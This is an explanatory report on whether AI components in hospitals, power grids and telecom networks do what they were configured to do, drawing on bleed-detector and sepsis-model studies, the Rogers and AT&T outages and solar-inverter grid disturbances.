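# Does deployed AI do what it was configured to do? Evidence and tests from hospitals, power grids and telecoms

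## What the assumption claims, and the terms needed to test it

Hospitals, power grids and telecom networks now rely on software that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An *AI component* is any part of a larger system that works this way, such as a risk score on a ward, a model that forecasts electricity demand, or a language model that drafts replies to a phone company's customers. The people who run these services usually treat an AI component much like a pump or a billing program. They assume that once engineers have installed and configured it, it does what its settings specify and nothing else.

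No one has a good count of these components. The security executive Srinivas Mukkamala writes in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover* that more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices have US authorisation and that about 81% of North American utilities use "AI-related technologies", though that phrase could cover almost anything. RAND Europe, in *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, describes limited visibility of where and how operators deploy AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that the United States is adopting AI faster than it is becoming able to guard against the risks.

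In an invented example, a model reads head scans in an emergency department. It looks for bleeding inside the skull, gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and moves any scan scoring 0.10 or more to the top of the radiologist's list. Its *configuration* is everything the hospital or vendor sets to determine its behaviour: the model version, the inputs it accepts (adult scans without contrast dye), the 0.10 threshold, and permission to reorder the list but not to delete from it or write a report.

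The claim that this model does what it was configured to do has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, it means only that a scan that scores 0.12 goes to the top and a scan that scores 0.08 stays where it is. This is almost always true, and a technician can confirm it in a minute, but it conveys almost no information. The hospital relies on the broad reading, which covers much more. Because the wording is the same for both, it is easy to take a check of the narrow claim as evidence for the broad one.

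### The six claims

Spelled out, the large claim has six parts:

1. *Target*: the settings state what the operator wants.
2. *Site performance*: the component performs here as it did in tests.
3. *Stability*: it goes on doing so.
4. *Limits*: it stays within its permitted range on inputs that nobody tested.
5. *Combination*: it works properly beside other automation and people.
6. *No other function*: it does nothing further.

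The assumption is true only if all six claims are true. If the claims were independent and an operator were 95% sure of each, the operator would be only about 74% sure of the assumption. The claims are probably not independent, but the calculation gives some idea of how much must be true for the assumption to hold.

The target claim can fail even when the software runs perfectly. For example, a hospital wants its most urgent patients seen first, so it installs a model that detects bleeding. A patient with a blocked artery in the brain and no bleeding may be just as urgent, but the model follows its settings and leaves that patient's scan where it was in the queue.

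Site performance is the claim that the vendor's test results hold at the hospital using the model, although the vendor tested it on scans from other hospitals, with different scanners and a different mix of patients. Stability is the claim that the results continue to hold over time. *Drift*, a change in inputs, outcomes or the relation between them, can alter the performance of a fixed model. A vendor's update can also alter performance, because it replaces the model under the same name.

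The limits claim concerns inputs that no test contained. Suppose a patient arrives with a metal clip in the skull and the vendor's scans included none. The model still returns a number between 0 and 1, because that is the only kind of output it can give. The operator needs a bound that holds even then, such as a check that refuses scans outside the tested range. For a model that sets the output of power stations, the bound could be a guarantee that no line carries more than its rating. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems designed for uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggle with cascading failures and crises, which exceed the assumptions of their training. If that is right, the limits claim is weakest during crises, when infrastructure operators most need it. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley,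 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, gives as one example of a trustworthy system a plant monitor that watches for changes outside its "verified regions of validity". Such a monitor requires someone to have established where those regions end.

Combination is easier to overlook. Suppose the radiologist used to read scans in order of arrival and now reads the flagged ones first. A bleed that the model misses then waits behind every false alarm, and that patient is worse off than if the hospital had never bought the model. This can happen even when the component performs as well as it did in its tests, because a miss does more harm once people have rearranged their work around the flags.

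Under the assumption, the AI also does nothing further. The scan model leaves little room for surprises because it produces one number per scan, but the software around it might still send images to a server that the hospital does not know about. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that when vendors are secretive, operators may not know about functions that make external connections or modify engineering workflows. A language model with access to patient records leaves more room for surprises because it can produce any text. It may have an *unanticipated capability*, something it can do that its specification does not mention and its operator did not expect.

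### Why settings do not settle behaviour

Suppose the hospital had instead used a programmed rule that moves a scan to the top if the referral mentions a head injury and the patient is over 65. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what it will do with any referral. They can also see, without testing it, that it would miss every bleeding patient aged 40.

The vendor of the scan model wrote no such rule. Its engineers collected scans that radiologists had already labelled, and a training program adjusted the model's *weights*, typically millions of numbers, until the scores agreed well with the labels. The configuration fixes those weights exactly, so in one sense it determines every score, and the same scan will always get the same one. But nobody can tell from the weights what score the next patient's scan will get without running the model on it. Checking whether that score is any good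 also requires knowing whether the patient was bleeding.

The operator can read the threshold and the permissions off a settings page, but has to measure how the system scores images. Any measurement covers only a sample, so results on 5,000 scans are good evidence about further scans of the same kind but rather poor evidence about other kinds. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risk, lists several differences between AI and traditional software, including the difficulty of deciding what to test at all and an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures".

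### Kinds of AI component

The six claims are more demanding for some kinds of component than for others. A *predictive model* estimates something, such as whether a scan shows bleeding or how much electricity a city will use at six o'clock, and a person or another program decides what to do with the estimate. A *control or optimisation model* chooses the action itself, such as the output of each generator or the tilt of an antenna. A *language model* takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An *agent* is software that uses one or more models to choose steps and carry them out, for example by running commands or changing records.

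| Kind | Hospitals | Power grids | Telecom networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive models | Scan triage, risk scores | Demand forecasts, warnings of equipment failure | Traffic forecasts, fault detection |
| Control and optimisation models | Heating and ventilation control | Generator dispatch, load balancing | Antenna settings, transmit power |
| Language models and agents | Draft notes, record summaries | Maintenance planning, search of manuals | Customer replies, handling of fault reports |

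The kinds differ most in how their errors take effect. If the scan model errs, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than she might have. An error by a control model may move a valve or a breaker directly. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly controls equipment because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment *operational technology*, or OT. NIST includes building automation, so hospitals have OT, as power stations do. The controller that regulates air pressure in the operating theatre is OT, but the scan model is not, because it only reorders a list on a screen. The Purdue Model, a common map of industrial sites, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at level 2, site-wide operations at level 3, and business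 networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners say that predictive models are typically at levels 0 to 3. Some level 1 controllers already run small pre-trained models that balance load or hold equipment in a known safe state. Language models are typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

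The Purdue levels fit a factory or a substation better than a mobile network, where much of the product is software. The separation between office and plant also may not last. *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, an essay on infrastructure security by the non-profit OpenMined, lists uses of AI that infrastructure operators have adopted, including real-time load management and, recently, decision support from several agents at once. Sheh and Stanley include agents that respond autonomously to cyberattacks among the systems that infrastructure may use.

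### Specification, verification and validation

A *specification* states what a component must and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. The scan model's specification might require it to flag at least 90 of every 100 adult head scans that show bleeding, and to give no score to a child's scan. The threshold of 0.10 is an entry in the configuration, not a specification. A hospital can have a complete configuration and no specification, and then there is no definite requirement that the model could fail to meet.

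*Verification* checks the component against its specification. For example, an engineer runs the model on scans with known diagnoses and counts how many bleeds it flags. *Validation* checks whether the component meets the need the operator installed it for, which here means whether patients with bleeds in the department now get a reading sooner. NASA phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" The scan model could pass verification and still not get any patient a faster reading if the night staff never look at the reordered list.

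In medicine, to validate a model can also mean to measure its performance on data that its builders did not use. A vendor can therefore truthfully describe the scan model as validated because it was tested on scans from two distant hospitals, and a buyer with an engineering background may take this to mean that it meets the buyer's own need. NIST takes definitions from international standards that are useful for three of the six claims. *Reliability* is performance as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions, which is close to the stability claim. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, which is relevant to the claims about site performance and limits.

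### Measuring a predictive model

Suppose the hospital scans 1,000 patients and 100 of them have a bleed. The model flags 90 of those 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. It leaves 855 of the 900 patients without a bleed unflagged, so its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 95%. The remaining 45 are false alarms, so 90 of the model's 135 flags are correct. This share, about 67%, is the *positive predictive value*.

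If the unchanged model moves to a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 are bleeding, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it catches 18 bleeds and raises 49 false alarms. Only 27% of its flags are now right, and radiologists who learn that about three flags in four are wrong may well stop hurrying.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Commercial products balance the two differently. The 2025 study *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three products for detecting intracranial haemorrhage (ICH, bleeding inside the skull) in routine clinical work. The product with the highest sensitivity had significantly lower specificity than the other two.

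Two further measures use the scores themselves. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank cases above non-cases. Its usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. If the scan model has an AUROC of 0.95, a randomly chosen scan with bleeding will score higher than a randomly chosen clear scan 95 times in 100. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 scans that score 0.30 will show bleeding.

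A model can lose calibration without any change in its AUROC. Halving every score that the scan model gives leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But if the threshold stays at 0.10, the model now flags only the scans that used to score 0.20 or more, so it misses some bleeds that it would have caught. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics, because a badly calibrated model leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. The same paper says that calibration may matter less when developers test a model on the population they built it from. A hospital therefore has most reason to ask for evidence of calibration when a model moves to a new site, where the population is different.

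The paper's core set of measures also includes one of usefulness, *net benefit*, which puts hits and false alarms on a single scale. With n patients and a threshold t it is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.10 gives t / (1 − t) = 1/9, so a hospital that chooses it has in effect decided that catching one bleed is worth nine false alarms. The first hospital above gets 0.090 − 0.045/9 = 0.085, which is equivalent to catching 85 bleeds per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The second gets about 0.013. Clinicians need to judge whether nine to one is the right ratio. That question belongs to the target claim because somebody, possibly at the vendor, chose the number.

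The invented model has a real counterpart. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month *silent trial* of version 1.0 of a commercial detector from Aidoc at Geneva University Hospitals. The software read live scans but sent its results to a separate archive that the radiologists could not see. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed bleeding. The software detected 278 of these (84%), with a specificity of 94.4%, and 73.2% of the scans it flagged did show bleeding. Radiology residents reading on call, judged against the same final reports, detected 96.4%. The comparison may favor the residents somewhat, because the senior radiologists who wrote the final reports started from the residents' drafts.

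The 84% is an average across different kinds of bleeding. The software caught 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding, but 58.5% of those where the only bleeding was subdural (between the brain and its outer covering). Many of the subdural bleeds it missed were layers a few millimetres thick. A hospital that sees more thin subdural bleeds should therefore expect lower sensitivity from the same software, even with identical scanners and settings.

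### The case for the assumption

There are reasonable grounds for trusting such a component. Its weights are fixed, so it does not wear out, and testers can reproduce a fault to study it. This is less true of language models because, as CISA and its partners note, their engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always give the same response. The component's use is also narrow. The scan model takes one kind of image and produces one number, and it cannot discharge a patient or alter a record because it only has permission to reorder a list. For a component like that, the limits and no-other-function claims rest largely on ordinary software restrictions, which engineers know how to check.

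Vendor testing also deserves some weight. As long as a design does not change, NASA verifies it once, however many flight units it builds, and then runs a smaller set of acceptance tests on each unit to find manufacturing faults. Copies of software are exact, so a hospital has less reason than NASA to worry about such faults. There are also good results from outside the laboratory. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies under real clinical conditions with sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96%, and the three products it tested fell within those ranges. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a 2025 study of 682 trauma patients, found that the software performed well alone and even better when junior radiologists worked with it. A 2026 review, *Artificial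 Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, includes a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

Yet a test result from one site may not hold at another. NASA tells its engineers not to rely on a reused product's "pedigree" in a different system, and to verify and validate it again for the new one. Pedrini and colleagues compared their result for bleed-detection software with those of five other studies of the same software. Sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%, while specificity stayed between 93.9% and 97.7%. They note that differences in method or in how common bleeding was may explain some of the spread. Even so, a buyer who had read only the best of the six studies would have expected the software to miss about 8 of every 100 bleeds, when at the worst site it missed about 32.

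The last argument is experience. CISA and its partners say that machine learning and statistical models have worked in infrastructure engineering for many years. Most operators can point to components that have given no trouble. This is evidence about failures that people notice, such as crashes or frequent false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence about misses. When a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a scan with a bleed that the software missed looks on the list like any other unflagged scan, and the radiologist who finds the bleed has little reason to report a fault. Researchers found the 53 misses in Geneva because they had stored the software's results and compared each one with the final report.

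## How far conventional automation does what it is configured to do

The obvious comparison for an AI component's record is the older automation around it, such as routers, relays and programmed controllers, whose behaviour people wrote down line by line. This automation also fails the broad reading of the assumption, sometimes on a national scale. AI played no part in the Rogers outage of 2022, the AT&T outage of 2024, the solar disturbances in California and Texas, or the Iberian blackout of 2025. Investigators studied these cases because they were large, so the cases show in detail how automation fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

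In the two telecom outages, equipment worked as configured, but a setting was wrong. In the grid cases, equipment did not behave as the grid operators' models had predicted.

### Equipment that carries out a wrong setting

Rogers Communications, a Canadian carrier, ran its mobile and fixed-line services over one shared core, the central routers that forward data across the country. In July 2022, Rogers had reached the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade of that core. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an investigation by the consultancy Xona Partners for the Canadian telecom regulator, the CRTC, reports that Rogers staff then deleted a filter while tidying up configuration files. The filter was on the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core.

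The filter had limited the routes that the distribution routers passed on. A carrier's routers use one protocol to exchange routes with other networks and another to share routes among themselves. Once the filter was gone, Rogers' standard configuration let the distribution routers copy the full list of internet routes from the first protocol into the second. The flood of routing data exhausted the core routers' memory and computing capacity, and they crashed. The deletion took effect at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, and the core began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, which came back gradually over the following day. Many could not reach 911 because Rogers' radio masts were still working, so their phones did not automatically switch to another carrier for emergency calls.

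The distribution routers did what their new configuration specified. A limit on how much routing data each core router would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

Rogers had a process for catching dangerous changes, and it initially rated the upgrade as high risk. But the algorithm that rated each change took earlier successes into account, so as the phases went well the rating fell to medium, and then to low for the change that caused the outage. A low rating meant that staff did not need a laboratory test, extra scrutiny or approval from higher up. According to the CRTC assessment, industry practice is to test this kind of change in a laboratory. The algorithm used the success of earlier changes as evidence about a later one that did something different. An operator who trusts an AI component because it has caused no trouble so far can make the same mistake.

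It took Rogers about 14 hours to find the cause. Its engineers normally reached distant routers through a management network that depended on the failed core, and most of the engineers had phones on Rogers' own service. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so they did not know which one to reverse. At first they looked at the core routers instead of the distribution routers.

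The US telecom regulator, the FCC, describes the AT&T outage in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). At 2:42 a.m., an AT&T employee expanding the live network's capacity added a piece of equipment that had the wrong configuration. AT&T's procedures required *peer review*, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live, but nobody reviewed this one, and a second employee was able to load it anyway. Equipment further down the line lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it on. Three minutes after the change, the network entered "protect mode", which AT&T had set up to stop faults from spreading, and disconnected every device.

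The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and more than 25,000 calls to 911 failed. AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but restoring full service took at least 12 hours because phones across the country tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them to the network.

Of the six claims, the Rogers outage mainly violated the target claim, because the settings did not match what the company wanted. At AT&T the combination claim failed as well. Protect mode worked as configured, and so did the phones when they tried to reconnect, but AT&T had prepared for a spreading fault and not for the rush of registrations that protect mode would cause.

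Both companies already had advice available to them. In a later notice on managing network changes, the FCC pointed out that the industry's best practices had been in place for almost a decade or more. AT&T has since adopted procedures that block maintenance work until someone confirms that it has been peer reviewed. Rogers has added overload protection to its core routers, replaced its risk algorithm and expanded its laboratory testing.

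### Equipment that differs from the operator's model of it

Grid operators use simulations to predict how power plants will respond to a short circuit on a major line, because they cannot cause one just to test every plant. The simulations use a mathematical model of each plant. Operators discovered only during real faults that the models of solar plants were wrong.

Solar panels produce direct current, and an *inverter* converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter's software constantly measures the grid's voltage and frequency and stops the output if either leaves a set range. Short circuits on power lines are routine, and protective equipment usually clears them within a few cycles of the grid's 60 Hz wave. Operators expect plants elsewhere on the grid to "ride through" such a fault, or keep generating during it.

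On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in southern California, the Blue Cut Fire, caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared them all normally, but solar plants lost output after four of them. The largest loss, 1,178 MW, followed a fault that lasted about four hundredths of a second and did not cut any of these plants off from the grid. In its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), NERC, the body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the loss to the plants' inverters.

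About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that misread the frequency. The fault distorted the voltage wave, which led the inverters to calculate a frequency of 57 Hz or less, although the true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz during the event. The inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, so a very brief misreading could shut them down for five minutes or more. About 450 MW more came from *momentary cessation*, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal. Another 100 MW or so tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

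Most of these inverters were following their settings, but manufacturers, plant owners and grid operators had different ideas of what the settings should achieve. A NERC standard defined a range of voltages and frequencies within which a plant's protection must not trip it. Outside that range, a plant was allowed to trip if its equipment needed protection, but many manufacturers believed it had to trip at once. Some manufacturers and owners also thought momentary cessation was acceptable inside the range because the inverter stayed connected, even though it stopped supplying power to the grid.

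Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found eleven such events in less than nine months, including the four on the day of the fire. These figures may be too low, because the monitoring system took a reading only about once every four seconds and could miss an inverter that stopped and recovered between readings.

Nearly five years later, a similar failure occurred in Texas. On 9 May 2021, a protective device failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa and caused a fault, which other equipment cleared within three cycles. According to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), the gas plant lost 192 MW, while solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW and wind plants lost 36 MW. Another fault near Odessa in June 2022 reduced solar output by about 1,700 MW.

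Conventional grid simulations missed this because they represent the three phases of alternating current as a single smooth, balanced wave and simplify the fast controls inside each inverter. They therefore show neither a distortion of a few milliseconds nor the trip it causes. *Electromagnetic transient* simulations calculate the shape of the wave in very small time steps. NERC argues that such studies, done before the plants connected, should have identified every performance problem in its solar disturbance reports, but planners seldom ran them. Some inverters also contained protections that the manufacturer had fixed in the device. These responded to the voltage at the inverter's own terminals, so a plant could trip while the voltage at its connection to the grid was well within the permitted range.

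Audits had not found the problem either, because they checked the plants' documented settings and not their behaviour, which the grid depended on. Owners documented, as the standard required, that their protection settings lay outside the no-trip range, yet plants went on tripping inside it. In NERC's words, the facilities were "audited on their documentation, not on their performance". Several owners could not say what equipment their settings protected, because they had chosen the settings to comply with the standard.

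NERC had already issued alerts after the California events and published guidelines in 2018 and 2019. By 2021 it had found that most of the owners knew of the guidelines but were not following them, and it called for binding rules on performance. The federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered new standards in 2023 and approved several of them in 2025. They require inverter-based solar, wind and battery plants to ride through faults in actual operation, record disturbances, and investigate unexpected drops in output. Some older plants can get exemptions if their hardware cannot comply.

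A plant can also fail to support the grid as expected while it is still running. On 28 April 2025 the voltage on the Spanish grid rose until generators began to disconnect to protect themselves. The disconnections pushed the voltage higher, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found in its final report on the blackout that voltage control at some plants had fallen short of expectations. Plants can hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any net energy. If a plant absorbs less than the grid operator is counting on, the operator has a smaller safety margin than it believes, and it may have no reason to notice while the grid is stable.

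### Which checks also work for AI

An operator who requires an AI component to satisfy all six claims is therefore asking for more than these routers and inverters delivered. That is a reason to judge AI by the same evidence as other equipment, which telecom and grid engineers already have ways of collecting. Their methods that rely on observing what equipment does are as useful for AI as for anything else, but others require someone to predict behaviour by reading the settings.

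Peer review depends heavily on reviewers being able to tell what a change will do by reading it. An engineer who knew Rogers' routers could have worked out what deleting the filter would do, but only if they also knew the standard configuration whose effects the filter limited. For the model that analyses head scans, a reviewer can spot a threshold of 0.01 where the hospital meant 0.10, or a permission to delete scans. But the reviewer cannot tell how the model will behave by reading new weights from the vendor. Peer review is still worth doing for an AI component, since a mistyped threshold can do plenty of harm.

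Laboratory tests do not have this limitation, but AT&T's failed to reveal its misconfiguration, and the FCC suggests that the laboratory may not have reproduced the live network well enough. Some AI components are easier to test in a laboratory than a network is. A hospital can run last year's scans through a new version of its model and compare the results with the final diagnoses, because the model's scores do not change what is in the scans. Replaying old records works less well for a model that dispatches generators, because each decision changes the conditions it faces next, and the records cannot show how the grid would have responded to a different decision.

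*Commissioning tests*, which engineers run on newly installed equipment before relying on it, can also be used on AI, but they give a weaker guarantee. Suppose a simple relay should open a circuit above 110% of normal voltage. An engineer who sees it stay closed at 109% and open at 111% can be fairly confident that it will open at 115%, because it follows one rule. Good results from a scan model on two patients don't justify the same confidence about a third, so the hospital needs many more test cases. The engineer's confidence can also be misplaced with conventional equipment if it contains undisclosed rules, as the inverters did.

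*Staged rollout* means applying a change to a small part of a system first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. It doesn't require reading a model's weights, and telecom operators can use it for AI functions too. The early stages have to test the same change under similar conditions, which the earlier phases at Rogers did not do. The operator also has to be able to contain a failure in the first stage. AT&T could not, and it lost its national network three minutes after changing a single piece of equipment.

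Comparing models with recorded disturbances is probably the method that carries over best to AI. After a fault, grid engineers can feed the recorded voltages into their model of a plant and see whether it reproduces the plant's real output. If it does not, the model is wrong, regardless of what is in the documents. The silent trial of the bleed detector in Geneva made the same kind of comparison. Both need good records and a reliable account of what happened. A hospital that does not keep the model's scores cannot make the comparison afterwards.

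Limits on the surrounding equipment are also useful because they work even if nobody understands the component. An overload limit on Rogers' core routers would have worked the same way whether a deleted filter, a broken router or an AI component had caused the flood.

There is little evidence yet on how often misconfigured AI will cause failures of this size. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), from the consultancy Gartner, forecasts such a shutdown by 2028, but the public release contains no data or method and refers readers to a report for clients.

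AI differs from conventional automation most clearly in how it can be repaired. Investigators traced 700 MW of lost solar power to inverters that tripped too quickly on a bad frequency reading, and the manufacturers could propose adding a short delay before tripping. Engineers can read that change and predict most of its effects. But no single weight in the bleed detector makes it miss thin subdural bleeds. The vendor can retrain the model on more scans of that kind, but retraining may also change its scores on scans it used to get right, so the hospital would have to test the whole model again.

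## Hospital models: what they were set to predict and how they perform at a new site

The solar inverters followed settings that did not match what the grid needed. A hospital model can fail in the same way if its developer trained it to predict the wrong outcome. This mistake is harder to spot because a settings page may not show which outcome the model was trained to predict.

### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

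Many US health systems give extra help to patients with complex health needs and use commercial software to choose who gets it. Need is hard to measure, but every health system already records costs, so developers often train the software to predict how much each patient will cost.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It covered about 70 million US patients a year, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same risk score were, using their active chronic conditions and signs that an illness was out of control. At any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker.

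The software predicted costs accurately, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient far below the first.

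Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the software selected for extra help. Without the disparity, they would have made up 46.5%. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how US hospitals govern AI, incorrectly gives these figures as shares of all Black patients. Using a target that was not based on future cost alone reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

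Checking this software against the following year's bills would have revealed no fault. Researchers found the fault only when they compared its scores with an outcome the model had not been trained to predict. Many fairness checks do not include such a comparison. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a team at the University of California, Davis, checked a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital admissions by comparing predicted with actual numbers for patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods. This would reveal whether the model underestimates admissions for one group, but not whether visits and admissions are a fair measure of who needs help. They may not be, because someone without a regular doctor may go to the emergency department with a problem that another patient would take to a clinic.

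### A sepsis model outside its developer's test sites

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that warns clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

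In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the test's main results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, according to *Bending the patient safety curve*. In only 7% of the sepsis cases, it flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in good time, which is when an alert is most useful. The sensitivity and specificity imply that the model flagged about 6,900 stays, or 18% of the total, and that only 12% of the flags were right.

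Patel and colleagues combined the Michigan study with two others, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 admissions in all. The AUROC was below Epic's range at every site, varying from 0.54 to 0.72, and the pooled figure was 0.65.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises afterwards. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name this as a possible cause, along with Epic's use of sepsis labels that did not follow clinical criteria.

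For some of Epic's other models, outside results have been closer to Epic's own figures. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for an index that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, compared with 0.80 from Epic's own sites. For an index meant to guide end-of-life care, they found 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. Some of the outside studies covered only cancer patients or only patients with COVID-19, so part of these gaps may reflect which patients were studied. Even for the deterioration index, results at single sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a buyer could not have predicted its own hospital's result from the average alone.

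### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version without the main faults of the first, and hospitals could tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and the model scored 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. This is good evidence that a vendor can fix a model after outside researchers find its weaknesses, and that local tuning can bring its performance up to the advertised level.

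But there are large differences between the four systems that the AUROC does not show. To compare them, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
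| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of its cases. Part of the difference comes from tuning, which left each site with a slightly different model. The rest probably comes from differences between the patients. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay, and Michigan and Oregon treat more patients who develop it during such a stay.

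The last column of the table matters because the model's sensitivity depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, because early scores are unreliable without one. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. A patient's family would count those cases as missed, and including them lowers the 60% sensitivity to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference depends largely on how quickly each hospital draws and tests blood, and has little to do with the model itself.

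All four systems had tuned the model, so their results are weak evidence of how it performs without tuning. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they evaluated it once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they evaluated it hour by hour.

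The gap comes from how the model was evaluated. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes. In the first method, a patient who developed sepsis is judged by their highest score in the eight hours before it began, and any earlier false alarm is ignored. A patient without sepsis is judged by their highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Both choices make the model look more accurate than it is. In the second method, the researchers took the highest score from the past two hours, repeated this for every hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears. By this measure, only about 4% of alerts were right, compared with 14.5% when the researchers counted whole stays.

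The hourly figure may understate the model's general performance. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but their sites had tuned the model, unlike the Tufts hospitals. The Tufts analysis also started two hours after admission, so it missed some of the more obvious cases. Both studies still show a clear drop from the per-stay figure. Vendors and researchers usually quote the per-stay figure, so a buyer needs to know which one an advertised AUROC refers to.

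### Fewer cases, more false alarms

Performance can also worsen at a new site where fewer patients have the condition, even if the model is as good as before at telling who has it. Where 2% of patients were bleeding, 27% of the invented bleed detector's alarms were right. With the same settings at a site where 0.5% are bleeding, it would catch 45 of the 50 bleeds among 10,000 patients and raise about 498 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be right. Radiologists would deal with about as many false alarms as at the first site but find a quarter as many bleeds.

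The four sepsis sites show the same effect. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the highest specificity (96%), but only 20% of its alerts were correct. In Oregon, specificity was 88%, yet 26% of alerts were correct because sepsis was about three and a half times as common among the patients tested there.

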